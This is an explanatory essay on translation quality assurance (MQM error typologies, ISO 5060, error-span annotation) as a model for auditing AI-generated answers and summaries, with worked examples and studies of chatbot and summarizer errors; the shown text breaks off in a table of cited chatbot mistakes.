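# Translation Quality Assurance as a Model for Auditing AI Outputs

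## How translation quality is checked

Translation quality assurance is how translation companies and their clients decide whether a translation is good enough to use. Clients order manuals, contracts and websites in many languages, and most cannot read what they receive. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)* (Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt, 2014) pointed out that this leaves them with no direct way to judge the work.

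The translation industry usually checks quality through a review called linguistic quality assurance (LQA). A trained reviewer compares a sample of the translation with the original, marks each error and grades it by how much it affects the use of the text. A formula converts the graded errors into a score, which determines whether the work passes. The most widely used version is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a list of error types with accompanying scoring models.

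Companies that run AI systems need to vouch for far more answers, summaries and reports than anyone can read. Translation companies have worked on a similar problem for about thirty years, so their method is an obvious candidate for auditing AI outputs.

### One job from start to finish

A translation job begins with a specification, the written agreement on what the translation must do and for whom. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2025) divides every project into pre-production, production and post-production. It requires a written specification that reflects the purpose of the translation and the needs of the client and the reader. According to ASTM (2025), one source text can have many correct translations, depending on the specification and the translator's choices. A reviewer without a specification therefore has no fixed basis for calling anything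 an error.

The project manager next builds a metric for the job. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an online tutorial on translation evaluation, lists its three components: a selection of error types, a scoring model, and a rule that converts the score into a pass or fail. No single metric fits every job, because the same mistake can be critical in one project and minor in another. If nobody wrote a specification, the manager reconstructs one from educated guesses about why the client ordered the translation.

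Next, a person or a machine translates the text, or a person corrects a machine's draft. Good reviewers are scarce and expensive, so the manager usually gives them only a sample, typically 500 to 5,000 words. Some companies review every tenth translation in full instead. At this stage, the reviewer marks up the text to reach a verdict on the translation. Someone who only wanted to repair the text could edit it directly.

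*Putting the Concrete Example Together* (2025), from the same tutorial, describes one such review of a 1,300-word English translation of a French text about a European Union resolution on electoral law. The reviewer worked through the translation segment by segment, a segment being the unit of text reviewed at one time, and marked six errors.

| Segment | What the reviewer marked | Error type | Severity | Penalty points |
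|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "November 11th, 2015", where the style guide requires "11 November 2015" | Organizational style | Minor | 1 |
| 1 | The word "electoral" missing from a description of the laws | Omission | Major | 5 |
| 2 | "Retained" for the French *retenus*, which here means "included" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| 3 | A semicolon in place of a comma | Punctuation | Minor | 1 |
| 4 | A word-for-word rendering, right in meaning but unwieldy | Unidiomatic style | Major | 5 |
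| 5 | "Draw up", where "establish" would be clearer | Awkward style | Minor | 1 |

The severity levels come from MQM. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) defines them by the consequences of the error. A minor error has a limited effect on the use of the text. A major error seriously damages understanding or use. A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm, and many companies fail a text for a single one. A neutral level covers changes of preference and faults that are not the translator's. The default penalties are 0 points for a neutral error, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 25 for a critical error.

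The six errors add up to 18 points. The tutorial's calculator uses this total and the length of the text to compute a score of about 96.5 out of 100. The pass mark is 90, so the translation passes.

Another client could have failed the same translation. Its 18 points in 1,300 words come to about 14 per thousand. Lommel and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the example of a legal translation buyer who tolerates 5 points per thousand words and a buyer of user-to-user technical help who accepts 28. The same six errors would fail the translation for the first buyer but fall well within the second buyer's limit. Three of the six errors, worth 7 of the 18 points, concern style, and the reviewer should not have marked them if the specification had excluded style.

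*Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), also from the tutorial, treats the pass or fail rating as the ultimate goal of the evaluation. In commercial practice, the marks then go back to the translator, who can accept or contest them. The final draft of the international standard for such reviews, ISO's *Translation services* (2023), has clauses on feedback and dispute resolution. The translator in the example might argue that "draw up" is ordinary English in a text about legislation. The dispute can be short and specific because the mark identifies two words and names a fault.

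The last step is corrective action, which ISO defines as action to remove the cause of an error. It involves finding out what went wrong and how to keep it from happening again, not just fixing the sentence. For example, in the open-source review workflow LocEssentials, translators see the marked passages on a feedback page, the organizers measure agreement wherever several reviewers read the same text, and the results guide training for both translators and reviewers.

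### Why the industry began to count errors

In the 1990s, the usual check was an opinion from a bilingual reviewer or a subject expert. *Metrics for Translation Quality Assessment* (Lommel, 2018) describes an American company that sent a trusted translator's Korean manual to an outside reviewer, who called it unusable and wanted it redone from scratch. Unusually, the company asked a second reviewer, who thought it excellent. The second reviewer explained that Korean has seven levels of formality. The translator had chosen a moderately formal one and the first reviewer had wanted something more formal, a disagreement that one line in a specification could have settled.

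Disputes over translation quality were common, and comments like "the style is off" gave translators little to act on. Many came to see reviews as a way for clients to renegotiate prices. Companies responded with scorecards, which were spreadsheets where a reviewer tallied errors under headings. Each company had its own headings, from 2 to 15 of them. The scorecards looked objective, but the tallies weren't linked to particular places in the text, so nobody could verify them afterwards.

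Two shared scoring models appeared in the 1990s, each combining a fixed list of error types with severity grades. The LISA QA Model, from the Localization Industry Standards Association, a trade body that closed in 2011, covered software and its documentation. SAE J2450, from the engineering body SAE International, covered only automotive service manuals. General Motors reported that applying J2450 to a 5% sample of its texts had improved quality, cost and time to market. But people used J2450 for marketing copy, which it was not meant for, and most users of the LISA model altered it. Lommel and colleagues observed in 2014 that a translation scoring 99% under one model might score 93% under another.

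MQM was a response to this fragmentation. Researchers at the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence developed it between 2012 and 2014 in QTLaunchPad, an EU-funded project. They compared nine existing lists and tools and found 145 error types among them. Only one, failure to follow the agreed terminology, appeared in all nine. The researchers wrote a common vocabulary from which each project picks the error types it needs, rather than a tenth list for everyone to follow. Two companies can then use different metrics and still mean the same thing by "omission".

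A second typology came from the Translation Automation User Society (TAUS), an Amsterdam-based industry association. In 2014 the European project's assessors warned that two parallel systems would confuse the market, and over the following year the two groups merged their lists.

Academic researchers began using the method later. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs contests between translation systems and publishes large sets of human judgements. It adopted MQM in 2021, the same year Freitag and colleagues argued that detailed marking by experts improves human evaluation. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) calls MQM the current state of the art in human evaluation of machine translation, but warns that as the systems improve, evaluation noise may outweigh the real differences between them.

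Overall judgement is still used because counting errors takes much more work than asking for an opinion. Lommel recommends starting with a quick overall rating. A text that clearly fails needs no detailed marking, and neither does one that seems free of problems, unless an undetected error would have grave consequences. ASTM has a draft standard for this kind of rating too.

Expert opinion also remains the test of whether the counting works. According to *Preliminary Stage*, a metric is valid to the extent that its scores predict what experts will say about a translation. The tally is therefore a stand-in for expert judgement, with the advantage that other people can inspect it, dispute single entries, and see which kinds of error recur.

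### ISO 5060 and the unfinished ASTM standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 5060 in February 2024. Experts from more than 30 countries worked on it for four years, according to the language-industry news outlet Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality*. The standard, ISO's *Translation services* (2024), covers evaluation by humans of human translation, machine translation that a person has corrected, and raw machine translation. Its seven main error categories follow MQM's top level, and it has three severity levels, leaving out MQM's neutral level. It also advises on sampling and on reviewers' qualifications.

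ISO 5060 does not cover corrective action or the wider process of assuring quality. A company that follows it gets a verdict and a way to settle disputes, but has to work out for itself how to stop the same errors from recurring. Balbo explains in *ISO 5060:2024* that the standard is guidance, so no company can be certified to it.

Balbo also presents the method as objective because reviewers judge errors against the specification rather than their own preferences, but that seems too strong. A specification prevents disputes like the one over the Korean manual. However, Lommel and colleagues, several of whom have spent years developing MQM, concede in their 2024 paper that qualified linguists still disagree about where an error begins and ends, its type and its severity.

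ASTM has been drafting its own standard for error-based evaluation, WK46396, since June 2014 and appears not to have published it yet. The draft's web page, *New Practice for Analytic Evaluation of Translation Quality*, lists its status as going to the next ballot level. ASTM's *Subcommittee F43.03 on Language Translation* page still lists it under proposed new standards, but that page may be out of date, since it also shows a superseded edition of the general translation standard as active. Practitioners already use the draft, which is the source of the tutorial's three-part definition of a metric.

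MQM is still changing. The web standards body W3C hosts the *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*, and one of the group's stated purposes is to update MQM for the effects of generative AI, including large language models. The group is concerned with translation by these models, and its stated purposes do not cover the answers, summaries and reports they also write.

### From one text to a whole system

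An AI output audit is a documented review of a system's outputs against stated criteria, meant to support a claim about all its outputs. That claim is broader than the one in the worked example, where the reviewer decided whether one text was acceptable. That text was finished, the client could pay for more of it to be read, and someone could repair it if it failed.

Whether a *system* is acceptable is a separate question from whether a single output is, because it mostly concerns future outputs. The evidence is a sample of past outputs and an argument that future ones will resemble them. That argument weakens when the users change or the developer updates the model. The two questions can also have different answers. If a system writes 1,000 summaries, of which 990 are faultless and 10 are dangerous, almost any summary a reviewer picks will rightly pass, but whether anyone should rely on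 the system depends on the 10 dangerous ones.

Companies accept or reject translations, and WMT compares translation systems, so the field has experience with both questions. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) argue that people who test multilingual language models are running into problems that translation researchers have spent decades on. A common way to test a chatbot is to ask someone which of two answers is better, which is an overall judgement like those in older translation evaluations. They examined data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users make such comparisons. In 2024, between 27% and 43% of comparisons ended in a tie, depending on the language. Across the six most common languages, the average share of ties had grown from 29% to 40% in a year. As models get closer in quality, asking only which answer is better gives less information about them.

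Averages were also misleading because they hid differences between languages and subjects. The team compared two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Aya's win rate was 0.49 higher than Qwen's on average, but it was 0.21 lower in English and 0.93 higher in Hebrew. In Chinese, the team could not tell which model was better even with 300 prompts. When the team sorted prompts by subject in a few of the languages, Qwen was clearly stronger on mathematics, machine learning and puzzles.

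Most of the remedies Kreutzer and colleagues propose are established practice in translation research. They want testers to prefer prompts written in the target language over translated ones, run significance tests, report results by language and task, analyze errors qualitatively, and publish their prompts and outputs. They also call for meta-evaluation, which means testing the evaluation methods themselves, and which WMT has done formally since 2007. Their own small meta-evaluation suggests that such testing is needed. Four AI judges, all now old models, agreed only weakly with human preferences, scoring 0.20 to 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

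This is good evidence that common ways of testing language models can mislead, but weaker evidence for marking errors by type and severity in a chatbot's answers, because Kreutzer and colleagues did not try that. They acknowledge that open-ended tasks are more ambiguous than translation and that some methods may not transfer equally well. They expect this difference to narrow as tests move towards tightly defined expert work such as coding and mathematics.

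The biggest difference between checking translations and auditing AI outputs is probably the source text. A translation reviewer can compare the translation with the original, and "accuracy" in MQM means agreement with that original, whether or not the original is true. An AI-generated summary also has a source text, but a chatbot's answer to a medical question often has none and seldom has a written specification, so an auditor must first decide what to check it against.

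## Lists of error types and what they are for

After deciding what to check a text against, an auditor still needs terms for what can go wrong with it. Translation reviewers usually take theirs from an error typology such as MQM's, a defined list of error types, usually arranged in a hierarchy. But reviewers can work without a typology, and WMT's latest collection of marked errors has no types, so it is worth working out what the types do before copying them for AI outputs.

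### The MQM typology

MQM sorts errors into seven broad classes, called dimensions. The table follows W3C's *MQM Top Level (October 2020)*, and the descriptions draw on W3C's *MQM Terminology* and *What is MQM*, a help page from the translation software company Smartling.

| Dimension | What is wrong | Some of the types beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | A term is not the agreed one, or changes partway through | Wrong term, inconsistent use of terms |
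| Accuracy | The meaning departs from the original | Addition, omission, mistranslation, untranslated text |
| Linguistic conventions | The text breaks the rules of its own language | Grammar, spelling, punctuation |
| Style | The text is grammatical but ignores the style guide or reads badly | Company style, register, awkward, unidiomatic |
| Design | The layout or markup is faulty | Length, truncation, broken link |
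| Locale convention | Data has the wrong local format | Date, currency, address and telephone formats |
| Audience appropriateness | The content does not suit the readers or their country | Culture-specific reference |

Older datasets call linguistic conventions "Fluency" and audience appropriateness "Verity". W3C's definition of Verity includes legal requirements, completeness and factual errors, so MQM puts factual errors under Verity rather than accuracy. The 2020 list has only one error type under audience appropriateness, the culture-specific reference.

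The types get narrower further down. Mistranslation is one type of accuracy error, and Lommel and colleagues give "false friend" and "MT hallucination" as types of mistranslation. (A false friend is a foreign word that resembles a familiar one but means something else.) *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) puts the complete collection, called MQM Full, at about 200 types. MQM Core is a ready-made subset with the seven dimensions and the types the industry uses most.

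Few projects need all of MQM Full. The project manager reads the specification and keeps the error types that could violate it. If the client supplied a glossary, the metric needs terminology types, perhaps with separate ones for a wrong term and an inconsistent term. If the translator delivers plain text and someone else does the layout, the manager can drop the whole design dimension. Where more detail would not help, W3C allows the dimension to serve as the error type, so a reviewer just marks "Style".

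Users can also add types. A W3C working list reserves identifiers beginning with "x-" for types that users agree on privately. The translation company LILT's review tool has an eighth category, "Source".

This freedom makes results harder to compare. *REBEAL* (2026) examined errors that WMT's reviewers had marked in human translations between 2022 and 2024, and the category names differed between releases. The English–Russian data for 2022 had a flat list of labels, while other releases had a hierarchy, sometimes with the name of the dimension missing. The labels had to match before anyone could compare, for example, how common omissions were in different language pairs. An auditor comparing this year's results with last year's has the same problem whenever the list changes.

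### One passage with its errors marked

In the tool that the tutorial uses, the reviewer highlights the faulty words, picks an error type and a severity level from menus, and can add a note, according to *Error-Annotation Stage* (2025) on TTT, the website that hosts the tutorial. The type menu contains only the types that the manager selected.

The French and English below come from TTT's *A Concrete Example*, and the error types and severity levels come from *Putting the Concrete Example Together*. The remedies in the last column are inferred from the error types.

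| French original | English translation, with the error span in bold | Dimension and type | Severity | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| le 11 novembre 2015 | **November 11th, 2015** | Style: organizational style | Minor | Send the translator the style guide |
| la loi électorale | the laws ("electoral" is missing) | Accuracy: omission | Major | Check the draft against the original |
| Plusieurs principes ont alors été retenus | Several principles were **retained** | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | Warn translators about *retenus* |
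| un scrutin de liste | proportional representation**;** using a list system | Linguistic conventions: punctuation | Minor | Proofread the English |
| la suppression du cumul de tout mandat national | **prohibiting the cumulation of any national office** | Style: unidiomatic | Major | Have someone revise the English for readability |
| constituer des circonscriptions | **draw up** constituencies | Style: awkward | Minor | Pass the note to the translator |

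The reviewer had choices to make even in this short passage. The reviewer marked the date as a style error, presumably because it is correct English and breaks only the client's style guide, but it could have gone under locale convention, which has a type for date formats. "Retained" is a textbook false friend, and a reviewer with the full list could have used that more specific label instead of mistranslation. The English also drops *alors* ("then") from the second sentence, which the reviewer left unmarked, presumably because readers lose nothing by it.

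The missing word "electoral" poses a different problem because there is nothing in the English to highlight. The tutorial's tool lets the reviewer highlight the French instead. Other protocols handle omissions differently, and two reviewers with different habits will seem to disagree about an error they both noticed.

### What a type adds to a count

Without types, the result for this passage would be three major errors and three minor ones. That is enough to compute a score, but it doesn't help anyone improve the next translation. In an example from *MQM-DQF*, a 2018 conference tutorial, a translation with an overall score of 96.3 has 100 for accuracy, 98 for fluency and 92 for style. A client who cares only about meaning can accept it, while a client with a strict house style knows to complain about the style.

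Types also help with finding causes. In MQM, an error has a type, a severity level and a root cause, which W3C defines as the proximate cause at the end of the causal chain. The type describes what is wrong in the text. Root causes, which explain how the error got there, have a separate taxonomy. Suppose a manual has the wrong name for a valve. The type is "wrong term", but the translator may have ignored the glossary, never received it, or followed it when the glossary itself was wrong. Each possibility needs a different remedy. The type narrows the search to the glossary and the people who use it, but someone still has to investigate which cause applies.

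Real lists sometimes mix types of error with their causes. One of the accuracy types in LILT's tool is "Improper TM match". A TM, or translation memory, is a database of earlier translations that software reuses, so this label describes where the wrong words came from. A reader who saw only the finished text could not confidently choose it. An AI audit that listed "retrieval failure" or "outdated training data" as error types would have the same problem, because reviewers can see that a date is wrong but usually can't see why.

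A third use is recognizing repeated errors. If a translator uses the wrong name for the valve forty times, a plain count gives forty errors, although one decision produced them all. MQM allows these errors to count for less when they share the same wrong words and the same type. Reviewers must record types to apply this rule as MQM defines it.

### Rules for doubtful cases

All of this depends on different reviewers choosing the same type for the same error, and many errors fit more than one. Under SAE J2450, the metric for automotive service manuals, a reviewer who is unsure between two categories chooses the one that comes earlier in the list, and a reviewer who is unsure between the two severity grades chooses the more serious. These rules make reviewers' choices consistent but don't make them correct, and they inflate the counts for earlier categories and the higher grade. That bias is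 sensible for a service manual, and probably also for an audit where missed harm matters more than false alarms.

Longer guidelines are meant to settle the doubtful cases one by one. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* (Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues, 2024) presents such guidelines for translations from English into Japanese, Korean and two forms of Chinese. The team first checked how reviewers had used a general list from Unbabel, a translation company. In 35.6% of the marked errors, the reviewer had chosen the wrong type or marked something unnecessarily, and for Korean the figure was 59.4%. This was partly because the list had been written with European languages in mind. Japanese and Korean use particles, small words or endings that show what role a noun plays in the sentence. The list had no type for them, so reviewers often marked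 a wrong particle as a wrong preposition.

The team added types for these errors and removed types that the languages don't need, such as capitalization. They also wrote decision trees, which are sequences of questions that lead the reviewer to an error type and severity level. They added a section on tricky cases, such as omissions in Japanese or Chinese, which have no spaces between words where a reviewer could put the mark. The reviewer should mark the word that the missing item belongs to or, if there isn't one, the unit after the gap.

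The new list worked as intended on a Chinese sentence about "1 wifi name". The translation had left out the classifier, a measure word that Chinese needs between a number and a noun. With Unbabel's general list, one reviewer marked the error as an omitted determiner and the other as an omitted word of some other class. With the new list, both marked it as an omitted classifier.

The overall results were much less impressive. Compared with the general list, average agreement rose for one form of Chinese, fell for Japanese and hardly changed for the other two languages. The experiment was not a very fair test, because it had only two reviewers per language and they already knew the general list well. But Silva and colleagues also found that reviewers could not agree on how to use the four types under mistranslation. A grammatical rule can settle whether a classifier is missing, but deciding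 whether a phrase is too literal or merely a poor choice of words takes judgement, and a decision tree only moves that judgement into one of its questions.

The same experiment included an older list with only 15 types, which did worse in a different way. It had two types under mistranslation, but some cases fitted neither, and the software did not let reviewers choose the general heading. Reviewers resorted to labels like "unintelligible", and often chose different ones. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this was unfair to the older list, whose designers meant the general headings to be available. An auditor who writes a short list should probably let reviewers choose the general headings too.

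### When the written definitions are at fault

Reviewers sometimes choose the wrong error type because the definitions are flawed, though the natural reaction is to train the reviewers better or replace them. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) develops a way to distinguish the two problems in work with codebooks, the written category definitions that social scientists use to label texts. The paper's material is political rather than linguistic, but a codebook serves the same purpose as an error typology.

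They gave an AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, the definitions and a set of texts that people had already labelled. For each recurring disagreement they read five to ten of the texts and decided which of four things had happened:

- The definition was clear and the model had misapplied it.
- The human label was wrong, or people had labelled similar texts differently.
- The definition was vague, incomplete or contradictory, and clearer wording could fix it.
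- Nobody had ever decided the question, so settling it would need a new rule.

Only a definition with the third problem was rewritten, and the new wording then faced texts that had played no part in the diagnosis.

The first codebook sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. The model did worst on "Other", recognizing only 42% of the reports that belonged there and labelling another 30% as assassinations. This happened because "Other" was defined as whatever did not fit elsewhere, with hardly any positive description, while "assassination" covered any body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing in the report suggested that the killer had singled out the victim. Tai and Li gave "Other" two explicit conditions and made deliberate targeting a requirement for assassination. On the new texts, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. (F1 runs from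 0 to 1 and falls both when the model misses cases and when it applies the label wrongly.) The score for riots also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, although their definition had not changed, because the vague wording of "Other" had been leading the model to put riots there.

The definition of another weak category, government attacks on civilians, stayed the same. The model found only 46% of those cases, but people had labelled nearly identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses in two different ways, and rewriting the definition to raise the score would only have hidden this inconsistency.

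The second codebook covers how politicians claim credit for decisions at European summits. After several rounds of training, the original team reached an agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Independent coders who had only the published definitions reached about 0.43. The original team had evidently learned conventions that were missing from the document, which is all an AI reviewer or a new contractor gets.

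A better match with the existing labels does not mean the new definitions are better, and Tai and Li did not test them on people. Some fixes also suited only one model. A clarification written for Google's Gemma raised Gemma's score on its target category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029, so an auditor should test the definitions with whichever reviewer, human or automated, will use them. The method needs only a few labelled examples per category and an afternoon's reading for each pattern of disagreement, and it would work just as well on a list of errors in AI answers.

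### Too many types, and still gaps

Popov and colleagues criticize MQM more broadly. They count 8 categories and 36 subcategories in the core version and consider even that unwieldy. They also think some types in the full list overlap, such as "Date format" and "Date/time", or "Unclear reference" and a type for ambiguous content. Some types are oddly placed, such as "Unjustified euphemism", which is under mistranslation but more obviously belongs under style. The list also has no type for tautology, the needless repetition of an idea, which is a common fault in Russian and French.

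These criticisms are fair if the list is meant to be handed to a reviewer. They matter less if managers choose error types from it, since a manager can drop one of two overlapping types and add a missing one. But someone has to notice the overlap first, and it seems easy to miss, since the W3C's own 2020 list has entries for inconsistency under terminology, linguistic conventions and style.

Popov and colleagues propose a shorter list in their protocol, RATE (Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation). The list has ten error types and an "Other" category, and reviewers who use "Other" must explain why nothing else fits. Professional translators applied it to English–Russian translations, grading severity from 1 to 5.

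| RATE type | Errors per segment | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 1.16 | 3.99 |
| Omission | 0.17 | 3.58 |
| Undertranslation (too general, or left untranslated) | 0.14 | 3.58 |
| Overtranslation (too specific, or added) | 0.09 | 3.65 |
| Fluency | 1.96 | 2.80 |
| Grammar, including punctuation | 0.68 | 2.38 |
| Style | 0.15 | 2.22 |
| Named entity | 0.13 | 3.31 |
| Inconsistency | 0.07 | 4.50 |
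| Do not translate (text that should have stayed as it was) | 0.02 | 4.38 |
| Other | 0.10 | 1.93 |

The first four types concern meaning, and the next six mostly concern form. Omission has its own entry because readers have no way of noticing a missing sentence, although they know something is wrong when they see an untranslated word.

The figures also show why it is useful to sort errors by type. The two types with the highest average severity, inconsistency and text that should have stayed untranslated, are also the two rarest, so a total of all errors would hide them. The reviewers' instructions describe inconsistency as usually minor, so the severity of the cases they found was unexpected, and a count alone would not have shown it.

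The shorter list also has drawbacks. Fluency (42%) and mistranslation (25%) together account for two-thirds of the errors the reviewers found. "Fluency" includes awkward phrasing, odd word combinations, tautology and confusing word order, so a high count doesn't much narrow down what to repair. RATE also folds terminology into mistranslation because reviewers can't agree on what counts as a term. That makes sense for comparing translation systems, where no client has supplied a glossary, but it would be a strange choice for a translation company whose clients do supply one. There is no evidence yet that the shorter list by itself improves reviewing, because the RATE experiment also changed the reviewers and the time they spent.

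### Marking errors without types

ESA (Error Span Annotation) simplifies further by dropping error types altogether. The reviewer highlights each error and calls it minor or major. A major error seriously changes the meaning, makes the text hard to read or makes it less usable. For an omission, the reviewer selects a "missing" marker. The reviewer then gives the segment a score from 0 to 100. According to Popov and colleagues, the scale has written descriptions at four points: no meaning preserved at 0, some at 33, most at 66, and a perfect translation at 100.

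*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) adapts the instructions for AI reviewers. The adapted instructions allow a reviewer to highlight either the word or just the general area of the error. They include a few strict rules, such as treating stray text like "Here is the translation" as a major error.

ESA takes about 30% less time than MQM. Popov and colleagues cite median times of 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM. WMT compares systems using the 0–100 scores rather than the marked spans, so the scores matter more. Marking spans may help mainly by making reviewers look closely before they choose a score.

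WMT's 2026 evaluation used ESA. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) counts 561,481 error spans in the released data, which covers the output of 48 systems. Reviewers graded 49.1% of the spans as major and 50.9% as minor, but the error category field is empty for every span. Readers can use the data to find out which system did best, in which languages, and where in the text its errors are, but they can't tell from the data as it stands whether the remaining errors are mostly wrong meanings or mostly clumsy sentences.

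Kanojia and colleagues still managed a good diagnosis with the same data. They had entered translations assembled by a program that chose, for each document, among the outputs of seven AI models. When the human scores were disappointing, they grouped the segments by the model that had written them. Segments from GPT-5.5 or Gemini scored within about 2 points of the six strongest competitors, while segments from the open-weight models scored 14 to 17 points behind. Those competitors scored about the same on both groups, so the gap came from the program's poor choices and not from harder documents.

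They found the cause from records of where each text came from, without using any error types. For AI systems, it is often easy to record which model version wrote an answer, which documents it retrieved, and which instructions it had. An auditor with these records can locate many faults by comparing scores between groups. But the translation scores could not show what was wrong with the weaker translations, which anyone trying to improve the open-weight models would need to know.

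### When an auditor needs types

An auditor who only has to decide which of two systems is better, or whether a system's average quality is high enough, can do without error types and use the time to read more outputs. Types are necessary when the specification treats some faults differently from others. If a company can tolerate clumsy summaries but not invented figures, a count of major errors doesn't help it, because an unreadable paragraph and an invented figure may both be major. The auditor also needs types if different people will fix different kinds of error, or to find out whether a particular kind has become rarer since the last update.

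Reviewers don't have to assign error types at the start. If the first reviewer marks the span where each error occurs, a second reviewer can add the types later, which is impossible if the first left only a score. One way to reduce the work is to mark spans as in ESA and then assign types only to the major errors. In the WMT release that would still mean classifying about 276,000 spans, but a random sample of a few hundred from each system would give a reasonable picture of the common types, though not of the rare ones.

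The list for that second step can be short. It is reasonable to split an error type in two if someone would act differently on each half. "Invented source" and "misquoted source" should be separate because the first requires checking that the source exists and the second requires comparing the quotation with the source. "Awkward" and "unidiomatic" probably don't need to be separate, unless the person fixing the text can say what they would do differently for each.

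## Marking errors in AI answers, summaries and other text

Because accuracy in MQM means agreement with the source text, a translator who repeats a French brochure's wrong height for the Eiffel Tower makes no accuracy error. That suits translators, who are not responsible for their clients' facts. For AI outputs, the same definition works only if the system had a text or data to follow. Otherwise the reviewer has to know or look up the facts.

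### Summaries and other text with a source

Errors are easiest to mark in summaries. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied hotel highlights, which are short selling points that an AI model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. The highlights for one hotel in Dubai included "wonderful views across the Hudson River". A reviewer can select those words, compare them with the hotel's description and mark them as wrong, as in a translation.

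The study used three error types. "Incorrect" content contradicts the description, "non-checkable" content does not appear in it, and "misleading" content takes something from it out of context. The first two closely resemble mistranslation and addition in MQM. Reviewers were not supposed to mark phrases like "a local gem", even if nothing in the description supported them, because highlights are meant to be flattering. The study had no error type for omissions, since a highlight has to leave out nearly everything. Both rules depend on the purpose of the text, so a summary needs a specification as much as a translation does.

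The reviewing was unreliable. The team paid 124 people recruited online to mark errors in 496 highlights, and two people read each one. They found no errors in 58% of the highlights, non-checkable content in 20%, misleading content in 19% and incorrect content in 7%. But only 24% of the reviewers passed the hidden attention checks, one of which was the Hudson River view. Experts then checked 20 marks of each type and found no error in slightly more than half of the marked passages. Reviewers often seem to have marked a claim because they couldn't find it quickly in a long description. The true share of highlights without errors could therefore be higher than 58%, or lower, since people who fail an obvious check may also miss real errors.

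A source also makes some very simple checks possible. On an older set of 120 highlights, Schmidtová and colleagues counted how many of each highlight's words also appeared in the description. This crude measure had a correlation of 0.63 with the share of people who thought the highlight contained an error, where 1 would be a perfect match. It can miss serious errors, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but hardly changes the count. Still, no similar check exists for an answer without a source.

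Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, compared span marking in three kinds of text.

| Text | Number of texts | What reviewers compared it with | Categories | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts, product descriptions and football reports that AI models wrote from data | 1,296 | The data | 6 | Mostly 50 online workers, chosen from 230 |
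| Machine translations from WMT 2024 | 2,854 | The original | 2 (minor and major) | Professional translators |
| News articles, mostly from propagandistic websites | 100 | Nothing | 18 propaganda techniques | Experts |

Marking the propaganda articles required no source because a fallacy or a loaded phrase is visible in the text itself. Some faults in AI outputs, such as repetition and self-contradiction, are visible in the same way.

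For the first two kinds of text, the team measured how far two people's marks overlapped, with a score of 1 if they chose exactly the same words and categories. The average was 0.13 for the texts written from data and 0.25 for the translations. The translations had professional reviewers and only two categories, so the gap doesn't prove that translations are easier to review. Neither figure is high, so anyone who uses the method on AI outputs will also have to deal with disagreement between reviewers, which translation companies have never solved. The team also examined 108 of the online workers' marks and found that only 45% were fully correct. The AI models the team tried as reviewers, all now old, did about as well.

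Those models also confused claims that couldn't be checked against the data with claims that contradicted it. Of the passages that people had marked as not checkable, the models labelled an average of 52 as contradictory and only 32 as not checkable. The difference matters in an audit because a claim that contradicts the data is wrong, while one that the data doesn't cover may be true, and someone has to look it up.

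The same approach works for medical notes, where errors matter more. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) developed a list of error types for AI summaries of medical text in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of the set-up. They found hallucinations (content with no basis in the original) in 1.47% of the sentences, or roughly 190, and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations, more than 80, serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

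In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented on AI summaries of patients' records also reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. Most of their feedback, which came in 147 sets of comments, was positive. One hallucination was a single word. The summary described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. A translation reviewer would mark the same kind of span.

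Marking where each error occurs can also help reviewers find errors in later texts. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 hospital visits and found signs that different types of error occur in different parts of a summary. If further research confirms this, doctors who check the drafts will know where to look for each type.

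### Questions with no source text

Unlike a translation, a chatbot's answer to "What does NATO do?" has no original text, though it may cite sources. In mid-2025, Microsoft's Copilot answered that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the membership to 32. The example comes from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published for developers and newsrooms. Copilot had cited a 2023 news article that was out of date. Because it represented the article accurately, its answer contains no accuracy error as MQM defines the term.

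The toolkit's definition covers both agreement with known facts and agreement with a cited source. A reviewer needs to check these separately, because a text can pass one check and fail the other, and the remedies differ.

| Answer | Does the cited source support it? | Is it correct? | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot: NATO has 30 members | Yes | No | The search, which found an old article |
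| ChatGPT, after Pope Francis's death: Francis is the current pope | No, the source had the new pope's name | No | The model, which did not follow its source |
| Gemini: a remark from a Radio France comedy segment, with a link to a *Telegraph* video | No | Nearly, since the segment did contain a very similar remark | The citation |

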